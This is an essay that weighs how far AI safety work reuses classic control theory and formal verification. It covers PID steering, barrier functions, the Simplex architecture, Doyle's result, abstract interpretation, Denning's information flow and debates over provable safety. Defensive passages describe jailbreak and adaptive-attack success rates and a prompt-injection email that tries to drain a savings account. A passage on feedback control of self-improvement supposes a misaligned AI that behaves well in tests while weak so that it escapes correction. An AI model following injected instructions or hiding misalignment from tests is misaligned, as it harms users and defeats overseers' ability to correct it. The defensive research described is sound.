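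Casper and Mindermann write that structured techniques for analysing risks before anything has gone wrong are common in nuclear safety and flight control, but not yet in the assessment of AI risks. They also write that certain methods for getting several AI agents to cooperate have not yet been applied to the most advanced systems. At least some AI safety researchers therefore know of relevant work in other fields and believe that their own field underuses it. This supports the critics' complaint that such work goes unused, but not their explanation, because these researchers already know about it.

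The dates in the reference list are also weak evidence that researchers neglect control theory in particular. Apart from the two papers just mentioned, the list has no older work on any subject, including neural networks and reinforcement learning, which nobody accuses AI safety researchers of overlooking. A general preference for recent references would be enough to explain the absence of Kalman's 1960 paper.

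A bias toward recent work would not keep out new control theory. Control theorists publish every year, and many now work on systems that learn, yet the section on control appears to cite none of their recent papers either. Part of the reason may be the report's scope, which is mostly general-purpose AI and excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars, where control theory applies most naturally. Otherwise, the writers either thought this newer work unhelpful or had not come across it, and neither explanation has to do with its age.

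## Older results from control theory and whether they are used

The 2026 Singapore Consensus appears to cite no control theory, but researchers elsewhere have recently applied PID feedback, set invariance and the Simplex architecture to current problems in AI. These methods brought some useful improvements, but most of their mathematical guarantees did not carry over to language models. Doyle's 1978 result about optimal controllers is a reason not to rely on optimality for a guarantee instead.

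### PID feedback

The thermostat described earlier was set to 20 degrees, but the room settled at 18. The heating runs in proportion to how far the room is below 20, so at 20 it would switch off and the room would cool again.

Engineers usually solve this problem with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which they trace to a 1922 paper by Minorsky. Write e for the error (the setting minus the measurement) and u for the controller's output. Then

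u(t) = K_p e(t) + K_i ∫e dt + K_d de/dt

where the integral runs from the start to the present and the engineer chooses the three K's. The proportional term responds to the current error. The integral term adds up past errors, so the heating keeps increasing until the room reaches 20 degrees. By then the accumulated total may be too large, and the room overshoots. The derivative term reduces the overshoot by easing off when the error is shrinking fast.

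PID feedback bears on a common problem in reinforcement learning, where a system must earn as much reward as possible while keeping some cost, such as its number of collisions, below a limit. The usual method subtracts λ × cost from the reward and adjusts the multiplier λ during training:

new λ = old λ + K × (cost − limit)

If the limit is 25 collisions, the system has 35 and K is 0.01, λ rises by 0.1. It keeps rising until collisions fall to 25, and by then it may be much too high. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) pointed out that this is integral control, because λ is a running total of past errors. λ therefore overshoots and oscillates, and the system repeatedly breaks the limit during training. They added proportional and derivative terms and got the best results up to then on Safety Gym, a set of simulated safety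 tasks.

*Saute RL* (2022), which proposed a rival method, later found no significant difference between the PID version and an ordinary one, even after a lot of tuning. In a task where a simulated car had to reach a goal, the average cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without it, but the 99th percentile was higher with PID (83 against 64). The rival method's average was 0.2.

More recent work applies PID feedback to language models. These models process text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. In activation steering, researchers add a vector to the activations to change how the model behaves, for example to make its text less toxic. This vector is often the difference between the average activations for texts with the unwanted feature and for texts without it.

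Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treated this difference as the error and the layers as moments in time. Seen this way, several popular steering methods are proportional controllers and should leave a permanent error, as the thermostat does. Nguyen and colleagues added the two missing terms. If r(k) is the difference at layer k, their steering vector for that layer is

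u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k − 1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k − 1)]

They built it on an existing proportional method called Mean-AcT, so comparing the two shows the effect of the extra terms. The table gives the share of replies to 1,000 prompts that were toxic, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Who judged toxicity | No steering | Mean-AcT | With PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Classifier | 4.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
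| Gemma2-2B | Language model | 13.4% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Llama3-8B | Classifier | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Llama3-8B | Language model | 15.0% | 5.1% | 4.4% |

PID performed best in every comparison, but by margins about the size of the reported variation. Most of the reduction came from proportional steering, which earlier researchers had developed mainly by experiment. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by one or two points.

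Nguyen and colleagues also proved that the integral term removes part of the permanent error. The proof concerns the average difference between two sets of texts, so it cannot guarantee that any particular reply will be harmless. The method uses feedback only while researchers compute the vectors from example texts. The vectors then stay fixed, so they do not adjust to what the model is writing.

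This case gives the critics some support. Steering researchers had been using proportional control without the integral term, which introductory control textbooks teach. But the early steering papers date from 2023, so the delay was about two years, and adding the term brought only a modest gain. Nguyen and colleagues also cite Minorsky's century-old paper, which shows that a paper's age does not always stop AI researchers from using it.

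### Set invariance and barrier functions

Engineers often need to know whether a system that starts in a safe region can ever leave it. The mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved a test for this in 1942. Suppose a system's state x changes at the rate x′ = f(x), and the safe region consists of the states where a smooth function b(x) is zero or more. Then the system can never leave the region if and only if b′ ≥ 0 everywhere on the boundary, which means the system is never moving outwards there.

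*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives the theorem in this form and adds that the slope of b must not be zero on the boundary. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) makes explicit that the system must also have only one possible path from each starting point. To see why, suppose x′ = 3x^(2/3) and the safe region is x ≤ 0. At the edge x′ is zero, so the system passes the test. But x = t³ is a possible path from the edge, and it leaves the region at once.

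A controller that reacts only at the edge may react too late. A control barrier function therefore sets a condition for the whole safe region, which in its simplest form is

b′ ≥ −γ b(x)

where γ (gamma) is a positive number. The system may approach the edge, but it has to slow down as it gets closer.

For example, suppose a controller sets the speed directly, so x′ = u, and x must stay at or below 1. Take b = 1 − x, so that b′ = −u. The condition becomes

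u ≤ γ(1 − x)

With γ = 2 and x = 0.9, u can be at most 0.2. If the controller outputs 0.5, a safety filter reduces it to 0.2, but the filter leaves an output of 0.1 unchanged. At x = 1 the limit is zero, which is Nagumo's condition. At x = 1.1 the limit is −0.2, so the filter pushes the system back towards safety.

The calculation assumes that the filter acts continuously. If it acts only once a second, and u stays at 0.2 for that second, x goes from 0.9 to 1.1 and exceeds the limit. In this example, the time between actions must be no more than 1/γ seconds. Language models raise the same difficulty because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

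Building such a filter for a language model requires choosing x and b. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes several choices. One group of researchers works with the text and filters out any next word that would make it too toxic. Another adds a single token to the start of every prompt and adjusts it to steer the model. For the second design, there is a proof that a toxicity classifier meets the definition of a control barrier function for almost any model weights, under mild assumptions, but the proof does not show that the classifier identifies toxic text correctly.

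Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, use the activations at one layer as the state. For b, they train a small neural network to give positive scores to activations from safe replies and negative scores to activations from unsafe ones. While the language model writes, their software checks the model's activations at every token and, if they break the barrier condition, makes the smallest correction that satisfies it. The software treats the activations as if it could move them freely in any direction, so the equation is again x′ = u, but with thousands of dimensions instead of one.

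The table shows how often attackers got harmful replies from four models. The first pair of columns gives the average rate across nine standard attacks, and the second pair gives the rate for an attack that adapts to the defended model.

| Model | Standard attacks, undefended | Standard attacks, defended | Adaptive attack, undefended | Adaptive attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
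| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% |

The adaptive attack is the more informative test because Tran and colleagues trained the barrier on the nine standard attacks, though with different harmful requests. The defence also helped every model against the adaptive attack, but Gemma still gave harmful replies more than half the time.

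Steering for safety made some models less useful. Qwen2's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 25% to 13%. When Tran and colleagues made the steering ten times as strong, the adaptive attack's success rate on Qwen2 fell from 25% to 13%, but the share of harmless prompts the model refused rose from 29% to 60%.

Another of their experiments suggests that control theory itself helped. They used the same trained barrier only to detect unsafe activations, then applied a standard fixed correction. This worked much less well than using the barrier to set the correction's direction and size. But their guarantee covers only the activations, relies on an approximation that holds for one step at a time, and depends on the barrier having learned what is really unsafe.

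*BarrierSteer* cites papers on barrier functions from 2017 and 2021 but not Nagumo's original work. Control engineers sometimes cite it, for example in *Control of Flight* (2026), a set of slides about aircraft.

Researchers outside AI have also repeatedly overlooked Nagumo's theorem. Ames and colleagues report that the mathematicians Bony and Brezis independently rediscovered it around 1970, and that researchers verifying hybrid systems apparently did so again in the 2000s. The original paper is in German and uses archaic notation. Menner and Lavretsky (2024) published an English version, *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*, to make it easier to read. The language and notation probably deterred more readers than a preference for recent work did.

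Control theorists themselves seem to have brought barrier functions to AI safety work on language models. Wei Xiao co-wrote both *BarrierSteer* and the 2021 paper on barrier functions that it cites. Paulo Tabuada, who helped develop the modern theory, co-wrote a paper on barriers for text generation for a 2025 control conference, and *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) cites it.

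### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture lets engineers use a complex controller without proving anything about it. They pair it with a simple controller they have verified and a decision module that watches the system and switches to the simple controller when danger is near. The usual citation is a 2001 paper by Sha, so this is the most recent of the four results. The system stays safe whatever the complex controller does, as long as two conditions hold. Starting from any state in some region, the simple controller must be able to keep the system safe, and the decision module must always switch before the system leaves that region.

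Suppose a complex controller is driving a car towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and the simple controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the decision module checks every half second, the car can travel another 10 metres before the next check. So the module must switch to the simple controller with at least 50 metres left, or more if the complex controller can accelerate.

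This design is attractive for AI because developers replace their models so often. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) explains that the safety argument is supposed to depend only on the gate that checks the model's actions, so a new model should not require a new argument. But the paper adds that nobody had stated precisely when this works, and that one widely used way of certifying the gate violates the conditions it needs. For example, engineers might find that a gate misses one in a thousand of the unsafe actions that one model proposes, but the next model might propose more of the kind that the gate misses.

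AI researchers still use Simplex. *GURU* (2026) cites Sha and uses the design in a system of AI agents for engineering work, where validated software replaces the simple controller and a set of rules determines when to switch. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses it as the basis for protecting machines that contain large AI models. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends it to perception in autonomous vehicles.

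The formal guarantees are harder to transfer than the design. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of language models' advice in industrial settings, borrows the separation between an untrusted model and an independent checker but acknowledges that it does not inherit the formal guarantees. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for changes that AI agents propose to cloud systems. Ordinary runtime safeguards enforce formal limits on a system's state, whereas this gate must judge what a proposed change means, and its judgement is only probably right. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls Simplex particularly relevant to language-model agents but leaves open how to adapt it, because these agents fail through faulty reasoning and ignored instructions rather than broken hardware or explicit logic errors.

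*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of a similar design. Most safeguards for language models block dangerous actions, but blocking can also be dangerous if the model is steering a car towards an obstacle. Pandya and colleagues built ReGuard, which combines a monitor with a fallback controller that takes over when the monitor detects danger. They trained both parts together by reinforcement learning in simulations. ReGuard's state is an encoding of recent text and actions, but its measure of danger is a quantity from the simulated world, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a shopping budget.

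In the driving simulation, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77% of trials, compared with 85% for a version with access to the car's exact position and 40% for GPT-5 with its reasoning set to a minimum. In the shopping simulation, ReGuard kept the total within budget from seven of eight starting points, but GPT-4o did the same with no special training.

Pandya and colleagues also tried a monitor that had learned to recognise only actions that would cause a failure at the next step. They paired it with a recovery policy that succeeded 82% of the time when it drove the whole way. The combination did little better than the language model alone, because the monitor often reacted too late for the policy to recover.

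ReGuard has no formal guarantee, and its fallback is another trained language model rather than a verified controller. Its monitor approved 44% of the actions from which the fallback could not recover. Pandya and colleagues cite neither Sha nor Nagumo, but they do cite many works on safe control, including Isaacs's 1965 book on differential games.

### Doyle's warning about optimal controllers

A controller that is optimal for a mathematical model can still fail when the real system differs slightly from the model. The standard example is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, which is designed for systems with linear equations and random noise that follows a bell curve. It minimises the expected value of a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. A Kalman filter estimates the state from noisy measurements, and the controller acts on the estimate as if it were correct.

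When a controller can measure the whole state exactly, the optimal design always tolerates fairly large errors in the assumed strength of its controls. Many engineers hoped the same was true of LQG controllers, which estimate the state from noisy measurements, but in 1978 John Doyle proved that these are not guaranteed to tolerate even small errors of this kind.

Doyle's counterexample is an unstable system with two state variables. Let f measure how strongly the controller reacts to its estimate, and d how strongly the filter reacts to new measurements. Let m be the true strength of the controls divided by the strength the designer assumed, so that m = 1 if the model is exactly right. The system can be stable only if

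1 + (1 − m)df > 0

or m < 1 + 1/(df). If f and d are both 10, the system becomes unstable when the controls are just over 1% stronger than the designer assumed. If both are 100, an error of just over 0.01% is enough. The designer can make f and d as large as she likes by penalising errors more heavily and assuming more noise in the system, and the controller is optimal every time. No margin, however small, is therefore safe for all LQG controllers.

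Control theorists responded by developing robust control, a way of designing controllers for a range of possible systems instead of a single model. In AI too, a proof of optimality is of little use without some idea of how wrong the model it assumes might be.

Perrier uses an LQG controller as a worked example of how control theory could help with alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The state is the list of a model's weights, w, the numbers that training adjusts. A score for the model's behaviour, such as its toxicity, is

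y = c · w + noise

where c is a fixed list of numbers that says how much each weight contributes. The controller adjusts the weights to keep y near a target, and Perrier notes that the combination of filter and controller has the lowest possible expected cost. The paper does not cite Doyle's 1978 result, though it recommends robust control elsewhere and cites a textbook on the subject that Doyle co-wrote.

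A more basic difficulty with the example is that y does not determine the weights. If there are two weights and c = (1, 1), y measures their sum but not their difference. Noise in training can make the difference drift without limit, and the controller cannot correct this drift because its filter cannot detect it. A real model has billions of weights, so a single score would leave almost all directions unobserved. Developers can read the weights exactly, so they do not need a filter to estimate them. But they do not have c, or anything like it, because nobody knows a simple formula that connects a model's weights to its behaviour.

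### Two arguments for control theory in alignment

Perrier uses this example, which is only a toy, to support a broader argument. Much alignment research reports how particular models behaved in particular tests, which makes it hard to generalise the results or compare methods. Perrier proposes dividing AI into ten layers, from computer chips up to society, and describing each layer's state, what people can measure and what they can adjust. A common mathematical language would then let researchers work out how a change in one layer affects another, such as whether careless preparation of the training data would undo the effect of a safety filter.

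Perrier anticipates the objection that language models are too large and complicated for control theory, and replies that control theorists have tools for uncertain systems and that even a rough model can provide useful limits on what a system might do. That is true of many machines, but robust control still requires a model and some limit on how wrong it is. An engineer can design a room's heating without knowing exactly how much heat the room loses, as long as she knows the worst case. Nobody has a comparable worst case for how a language model's honesty will change in training.

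Beren Millidge makes a different argument in *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025), which is about recursive self-improvement (RSI), where an AI system repeatedly makes itself more capable. Some theorists fear that developers would have to give such a system exactly the right values at the start, because small errors could grow with every round. Millidge compares this to sending a rocket to Mars by choosing the perfect launch angle and never steering, which would be hopeless. Real rockets reach Mars because they measure their course and correct it on the way.

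A small calculation illustrates the analogy. Suppose a system's values are off by 0.01 at the start and each round of self-improvement makes the error 10% larger. After 100 rounds the error is about 138. If developers instead remove a fifth of the error after each round, it shrinks by 12% a round and soon almost disappears. Even if every round also adds a new error of 0.01, the total never rises above about 0.083, so the developers don't need perfect values at the start or an exact theory of how values change.

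But developers need to detect the error. If their tests miss some kinds of misalignment, those kinds still grow to 138. Millidge acknowledges this and says developers would need tests that cover most of the ways values can drift, reliable methods of correction, a mathematical definition of the target, and short delays. Even a crude controller works only if its corrections push in the right direction. Millidge suggests that developers could deal with delay by pausing the system after each round, which is not possible with a rocket.

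The analogy is weakest where the system might resist correction. Unlike a rocket, which does not hide its position from its instruments, an AI system whose goals were wrong from the beginning might behave well in tests for as long as it was too weak to do otherwise. The measured error would then be close to zero when the real error was large. Millidge's plan assumes that the system starts out well aligned and so does not work against the people correcting it.

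### The missing state

Both arguments face the same objection. Theorems about feedback need a state, equations for how it changes, and a measurable error, and it is not obvious that language models have these.

Part of the objection is too strong. A language model is a computer program, so it has a state and exact rules for how that state changes. The text so far, together with the weights, determines the probability of every possible next token. The equations are far too complicated to analyse by hand, but researchers can run them as often as they like, which lets them know more about the model than most engineers know about an aircraft.

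The harder problem is defining which states are safe. Nagumo's theorem takes as given a function b that specifies the safe states. For a car near a wall, b is just the distance to the wall, but for harmful text, researchers have to train a classifier and hope it is accurate.

| System | State | Measure of error or danger | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID steering (Nguyen and colleagues) | Average activations at each layer | Difference between the averages for two sets of texts | The average difference, approximately |
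| *BarrierSteer* (Tran and colleagues) | Activations at one layer | Score from a trained classifier | The classifier's score, approximately |
| ReGuard (Pandya and colleagues) | Encoding of recent text and actions | Distance to an obstacle, or money left in a budget | No formal guarantee |

ReGuard has the best measure of danger but no guarantee, because its monitor has to predict what will happen outside the model. The other two systems have guarantees about numbers inside the model, which are only indirect signs of what people care about. Tran and colleagues' results show that such signs can still be useful, since attacks succeeded less often even though nobody had proved that the text would be harmless.

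The objection is therefore more serious for some tasks than for others. For an AI agent that spends money, the state can include the account balance, each purchase changes the balance by a known amount, and a simple filter can block any purchase that would take it below a limit. The old theorems apply to that part almost unchanged. For an agent that might deceive its users, researchers would first have to find something measurable that reliably separates honest from dishonest behaviour.

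## Older results from formal verification and whether they are used

Formal verification, like control theory, needs an exact statement of what counts as safe. Where researchers have one, they have openly reused two results from the 1970s, one on approximating what a program can do and one on tracking where information goes. It is more plausible that they forgot an old dispute about what a proof can show about a real machine, which resumed in AI safety in the 2020s.

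### Abstract interpretation

Most programs have too many inputs to test them all. In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot published abstract interpretation, a general method for covering all the inputs at once. The analyst replaces exact values with rough descriptions, such as intervals, and runs the program on the descriptions. Each step must give a description wide enough to include every value the real program could produce. If nothing in the final description breaks the specification, no run of the program can break it. The description may also include values that never occur, so the analysis can raise false alarms.

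The method bears on a well-known weakness of neural networks. A tiny change to an image can make a classifier give a different answer, and developers would like to prove that no change below a certain size will do so. Take a single neuron that computes

y = max(0, 2x − 1)

and suppose x can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Doubling gives the interval [0.8, 1.2], subtracting 1 gives [−0.2, 0.2], and replacing negative values with zero gives [0, 0.2]. Three lines of arithmetic have covered infinitely many inputs.

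Intervals lose information, however. Suppose the specification requires y to be at least 0.3 less than x. The largest y is 0.2 and the smallest x is 0.4, so all the intervals can show is that y is at least 0.2 less than x, and the proof fails. In fact y is largest when x is largest, and the intervals do not record this. A better description keeps a relation between the two. The graph of y bends upwards, so between x = 0.4 and x = 0.6 it lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints:

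y ≤ x − 0.4

This proves that y is always at least 0.4 less than x, which satisfies the specification. The looseness builds up from layer to layer in a deep network, so modern tools keep relations like this one and split difficult ranges into smaller pieces.

The researchers who brought abstract interpretation to neural networks openly acknowledged its origin. Pulina and Tacchella used it on small networks in 2010. In 2018 Gehr, Mirman and colleagues named their tool AI², for "Abstract Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence".

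These tools can now handle fairly large networks. The 2022 edition of an annual competition for neural-network verifiers included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The problems ranged from changing one pixel to changing the whole image slightly, and changes to only a few pixels are much easier to verify. Leading language models are far larger, and their desired behavior is also harder to specify. It is easy to specify that an image's label must stay the same, but nobody has written a specification for "the reply must be harmless".

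### Denning's model of information flow

An AI agent that reads email or web pages is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper on secure information flow was about keeping secrets inside computers, but it also offers a way to limit the damage from these attacks.

In Denning's model, every piece of data has a label, and information may flow only to a label at least as restrictive as its own, so public data may go into a secret file but secret data may not go into a public one. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the least restrictive label that covers both. A report based on a medical record and a bank statement, for example, may go only to people cleared to see both. Denning required the labels to form a lattice, a mathematical structure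 in which such a label always exists. The flow rule also applies when data only affects a program's decisions, because a program that prints "yes" whenever a secret number is even leaks information about the number without copying it.

For prompt injection, the labels record trust instead of secrecy, a variant that Kenneth Biba worked out in the 1970s. Let 0 mean that data came from the user and 1 that it may have come from a stranger. Then

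label of result = max(label of a, label of b)

and the agent may take a risky action only if everything that determined the action has the label 0.

Language models make this difficult because anything a model reads can influence everything it writes afterwards. Once an agent has read one email from a stranger, all its later output has the label 1, and a strict rule would stop it from doing anything important.

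Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues found a way around this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, uses two language models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second extracts information from untrusted text but cannot take actions. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks each action against the rules before carrying it out.

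Suppose a user asks such an agent to pay an emailed invoice, and the email contains a hidden instruction to empty the user's savings account. The first model never reads the email, so the instruction cannot change the plan. The account number on the invoice still has the label 1, and a sensible rule would make the software ask the user before sending money to an unfamiliar account.

With provable security, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test of AI agents, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The guarantee covers the agent's actions but not the truth of what it says, so a malicious email could still lead the agent to summarize it misleadingly. Someone also has to write the rules, and users who get too many requests for confirmation may start approving them without looking.

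At Microsoft, Costa, Köpf and colleagues built a similar system in the same year, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. The CaMeL paper also lists information-flow control among the ideas it borrows. Most members of both teams are security researchers who would already have known these ideas, just as the people who brought barrier functions to language models were control theorists.

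### An old dispute about proofs and machines

In 1979 the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis published an attack on program verification. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use the result in their own work, which exposes mistakes. In their view, a proof that a program is correct never goes through this process because it is too long and tedious for anyone to want to read. They added that the specification of a real program can be about as long and messy as the program itself, and that a small change to the program might require a new proof.

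The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in 1988. A proof about a program assumes things about the machine, such as that its "add" instruction produces the sum of two numbers. This is true by definition for an abstract machine but is an empirical claim about a physical chip, which might be faulty. The proof's conclusion is therefore certain only for the abstract machine. In 1994, for example, Intel's Pentium chip was found to divide certain numbers incorrectly. A flawless proof that assumed correct division would not have protected anyone who ran the program on that chip.

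Fetzer's article angered many people who worked on verification. Ten of them, including the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, signed a letter of protest. They said he had misrepresented their field, whose members already knew that their proofs were about models.

The gap Fetzer described still causes problems. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published on kirancodes.me, describes tests of a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that had been proved correct in the language Lean. The tests found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the verified program needs to run.

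### The debate about guaranteed safety

Several AI researchers have proposed using proofs to control very capable AI systems. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) describe proof as humanity's most powerful tool for this, because even the most intelligent system cannot prove something false. They build on proof-carrying code, which they credit to George Necula's 1998 thesis. With this method, a program comes with a proof that it meets the user's specification, and the user's computer checks the proof before running the program. The user doesn't have to trust the program's supplier, which could be a malicious AI system. Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea to hardware, such as DNA synthesisers and drones that would not operate without a valid proof.

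*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier guarantees that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The world model must include all relevant effects and, if feasible, overestimate them, the same precaution the Cousots took with programs.

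Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replied that proofs are about symbols, not the world. One of his examples is the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software was free of certain kinds of internal bugs, but the tool could not show that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that found that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounted for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

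Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the world models the proposals need. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless could require simulating its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a perfect proof about a machine, the user would need to know that the machine in front of her is the one the proof describes.

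A commenter on Dickson's post replied that this example is an objection to a stronger claim than the one in the proposals. A synthesiser that provably refuses to make listed pathogens needs a list and a correct program for comparing orders with it, not a model of the human body. This is a much narrower problem, although the proof would not cover a new pathogen that nobody had thought to list.

Omohundro answered that physicists already have equations for everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers have reliable models based on them. He mainly wanted to protect infrastructure, such as computers and cryptographic systems, from attacks by AI, and people could design that infrastructure to be easy to verify. Other participants doubted that engineers could connect the fundamental equations to everyday materials well enough for a proof. One pointed out that proving a program does what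 its owner wants is much easier than proving it will never harm any other system on the internet, because the second proof would need a description of all those systems.

Models can make things much safer without giving certainty. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Dickson accepts that such estimates are useful but objects to calling them guarantees.

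### Did anyone need the older papers?

The first objection in Dickson's post is essentially Fetzer's, but none of the post's 14 references is to Fetzer or to De Millo and his co-authors. Dickson writes that engineers have understood such limits of verification for decades and finds it puzzling that its leading advocates mostly dismiss them. Dickson is therefore complaining about neglect, but doesn't cite the papers that would have best supported the complaint. Tegmark and Omohundro give a short history of mathematical proof from Aristotle to Lean, which includes the rise of formal methods in the 1980s but doesn't mention that anyone disputed what those methods could show. They do recommend a later book by Leveson, who had taken part in the dispute.

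Omitting Fetzer probably made little difference to Dickson, who reached the same conclusion from practical experience and had better examples, though Fetzer's distinction between abstract and physical machines would have shortened his argument. The distinction would not have changed the definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which already includes Fetzer's main point in the words "relative to the world model".

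*Provably safe systems* had more to gain from the older work. Tegmark and Omohundro write that the behaviour of "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled as formal systems", and call it "provably physically impossible" for a system under their scheme to break its contract. A reader of Fetzer's 1988 paper would have asked how anyone could prove that the hardware matches its model. Omohundro defended his position when Dickson put much the same objection to him directly, so reading Fetzer might have made him more careful with his wording but is unlikely to have changed his mind.

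The objection also appears in AI safety work. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that a safety proof based on current physics would still be relevant after physicists revised their theories. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) treats a proof's assumptions as the conditions that give it meaning, not as a weakness. People keep arriving at Fetzer's point independently, so the field still has the idea even though it doesn't cite him.

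De Millo and his co-authors worried about unread proofs and about specifications. Software can now check a proof that no person will ever read, and Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI system writes nonsense, because the proof checker will reject it. This removes much of the first worry. The worry about specifications remains, since a checker cannot determine whether the proven property is the one people wanted. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck as proofs have become easier to produce. People still need to read and argue about the specification, much as mathematicians do about a theorem.

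### What Rice's theorem rules out

People in these debates sometimes cite a much older result as a reason verification must fail. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on what programs compute and holds for some programs but not all.

To prove this, suppose such an algorithm exists and that a program which runs forever on every input lacks the property. Let Q be a program that has the property. To find out whether another program, M, stops on a certain input, we can write a third program that first runs M on that input and then, if M stops, does whatever Q does. This third program has the property if M stops and lacks it if M runs forever. We could then use the algorithm to determine whether any given program stops on a given input, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that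 no algorithm can do. If the program that runs forever has the property instead, the same argument works with a Q that lacks it.

The theorem rules out a method that works for *every* program, but proofs about particular programs are still possible, such as the short proof, described earlier, that an averaging program never divides by zero. Abstract interpretation also avoids this limit because it can return "don't know", as the intervals did in the example with the neuron. Programmers can also restrict themselves to programs that come with a proof, which was Omohundro's reply to people who cited Turing's result against him.

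The theorem doesn't apply to a neural network that runs for a fixed number of steps on inputs of a fixed size, since an algorithm could in principle try every input, but verification can take too long. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of networks made of neurons like the one above is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponentially longer as networks grow.

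AI safety researchers still use these results. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca and colleagues used Turing's result to argue that no algorithm could decide, for every program, whether running it would harm people, and Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm could always recognise a superintelligent machine. These conclusions hold for arbitrary programs, but developers who want a safe system can choose which program to build.

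### What happened when proofs became cheaper

AI has recently made proofs much easier to produce, which provides a rough test of whether researchers had forgotten about verification or knew about it but found it too much work. If it was too much work, they should start using it soon after proofs become easier, but easier proofs would not by themselves remind researchers who had forgotten about it.

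Verification used to take a great deal of work. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what all the others can do. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) says that the proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler itself, and that this kind of effort limits how much software people verify.

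Moving an existing proof to new hardware is slow too. Proofcraft, the company that maintains the seL4 proofs, finished the proof of basic correctness for a newer type of processor in 2024 and another part in 2025. It announced in August 2026 that it had completed the security proofs for that processor (Proofcraft, 2026).

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's model Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. It turned each test into a mathematical statement covering all inputs below a certain size and then wrote a proof. The proofs cover 239 fuzz-test entry points (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026) and run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude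 Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

| | seL4 | The 123 libraries |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof shows | The code does what its specification says | Test programs finish without a crash, memory error or failed check |
| Scope | 8,700 lines of code | 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes |
| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | About 180 million lines |
| Effort | 20 person-years | A few weeks |

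The two projects are not directly comparable, because the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel is supposed to do, whereas a library that passes the new proofs could still give wrong answers. The proofs also rest on a model of the processor and of the Linux operating system, so Fetzer's gap remains. Even so, nobody had verified existing software on this scale before, and Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

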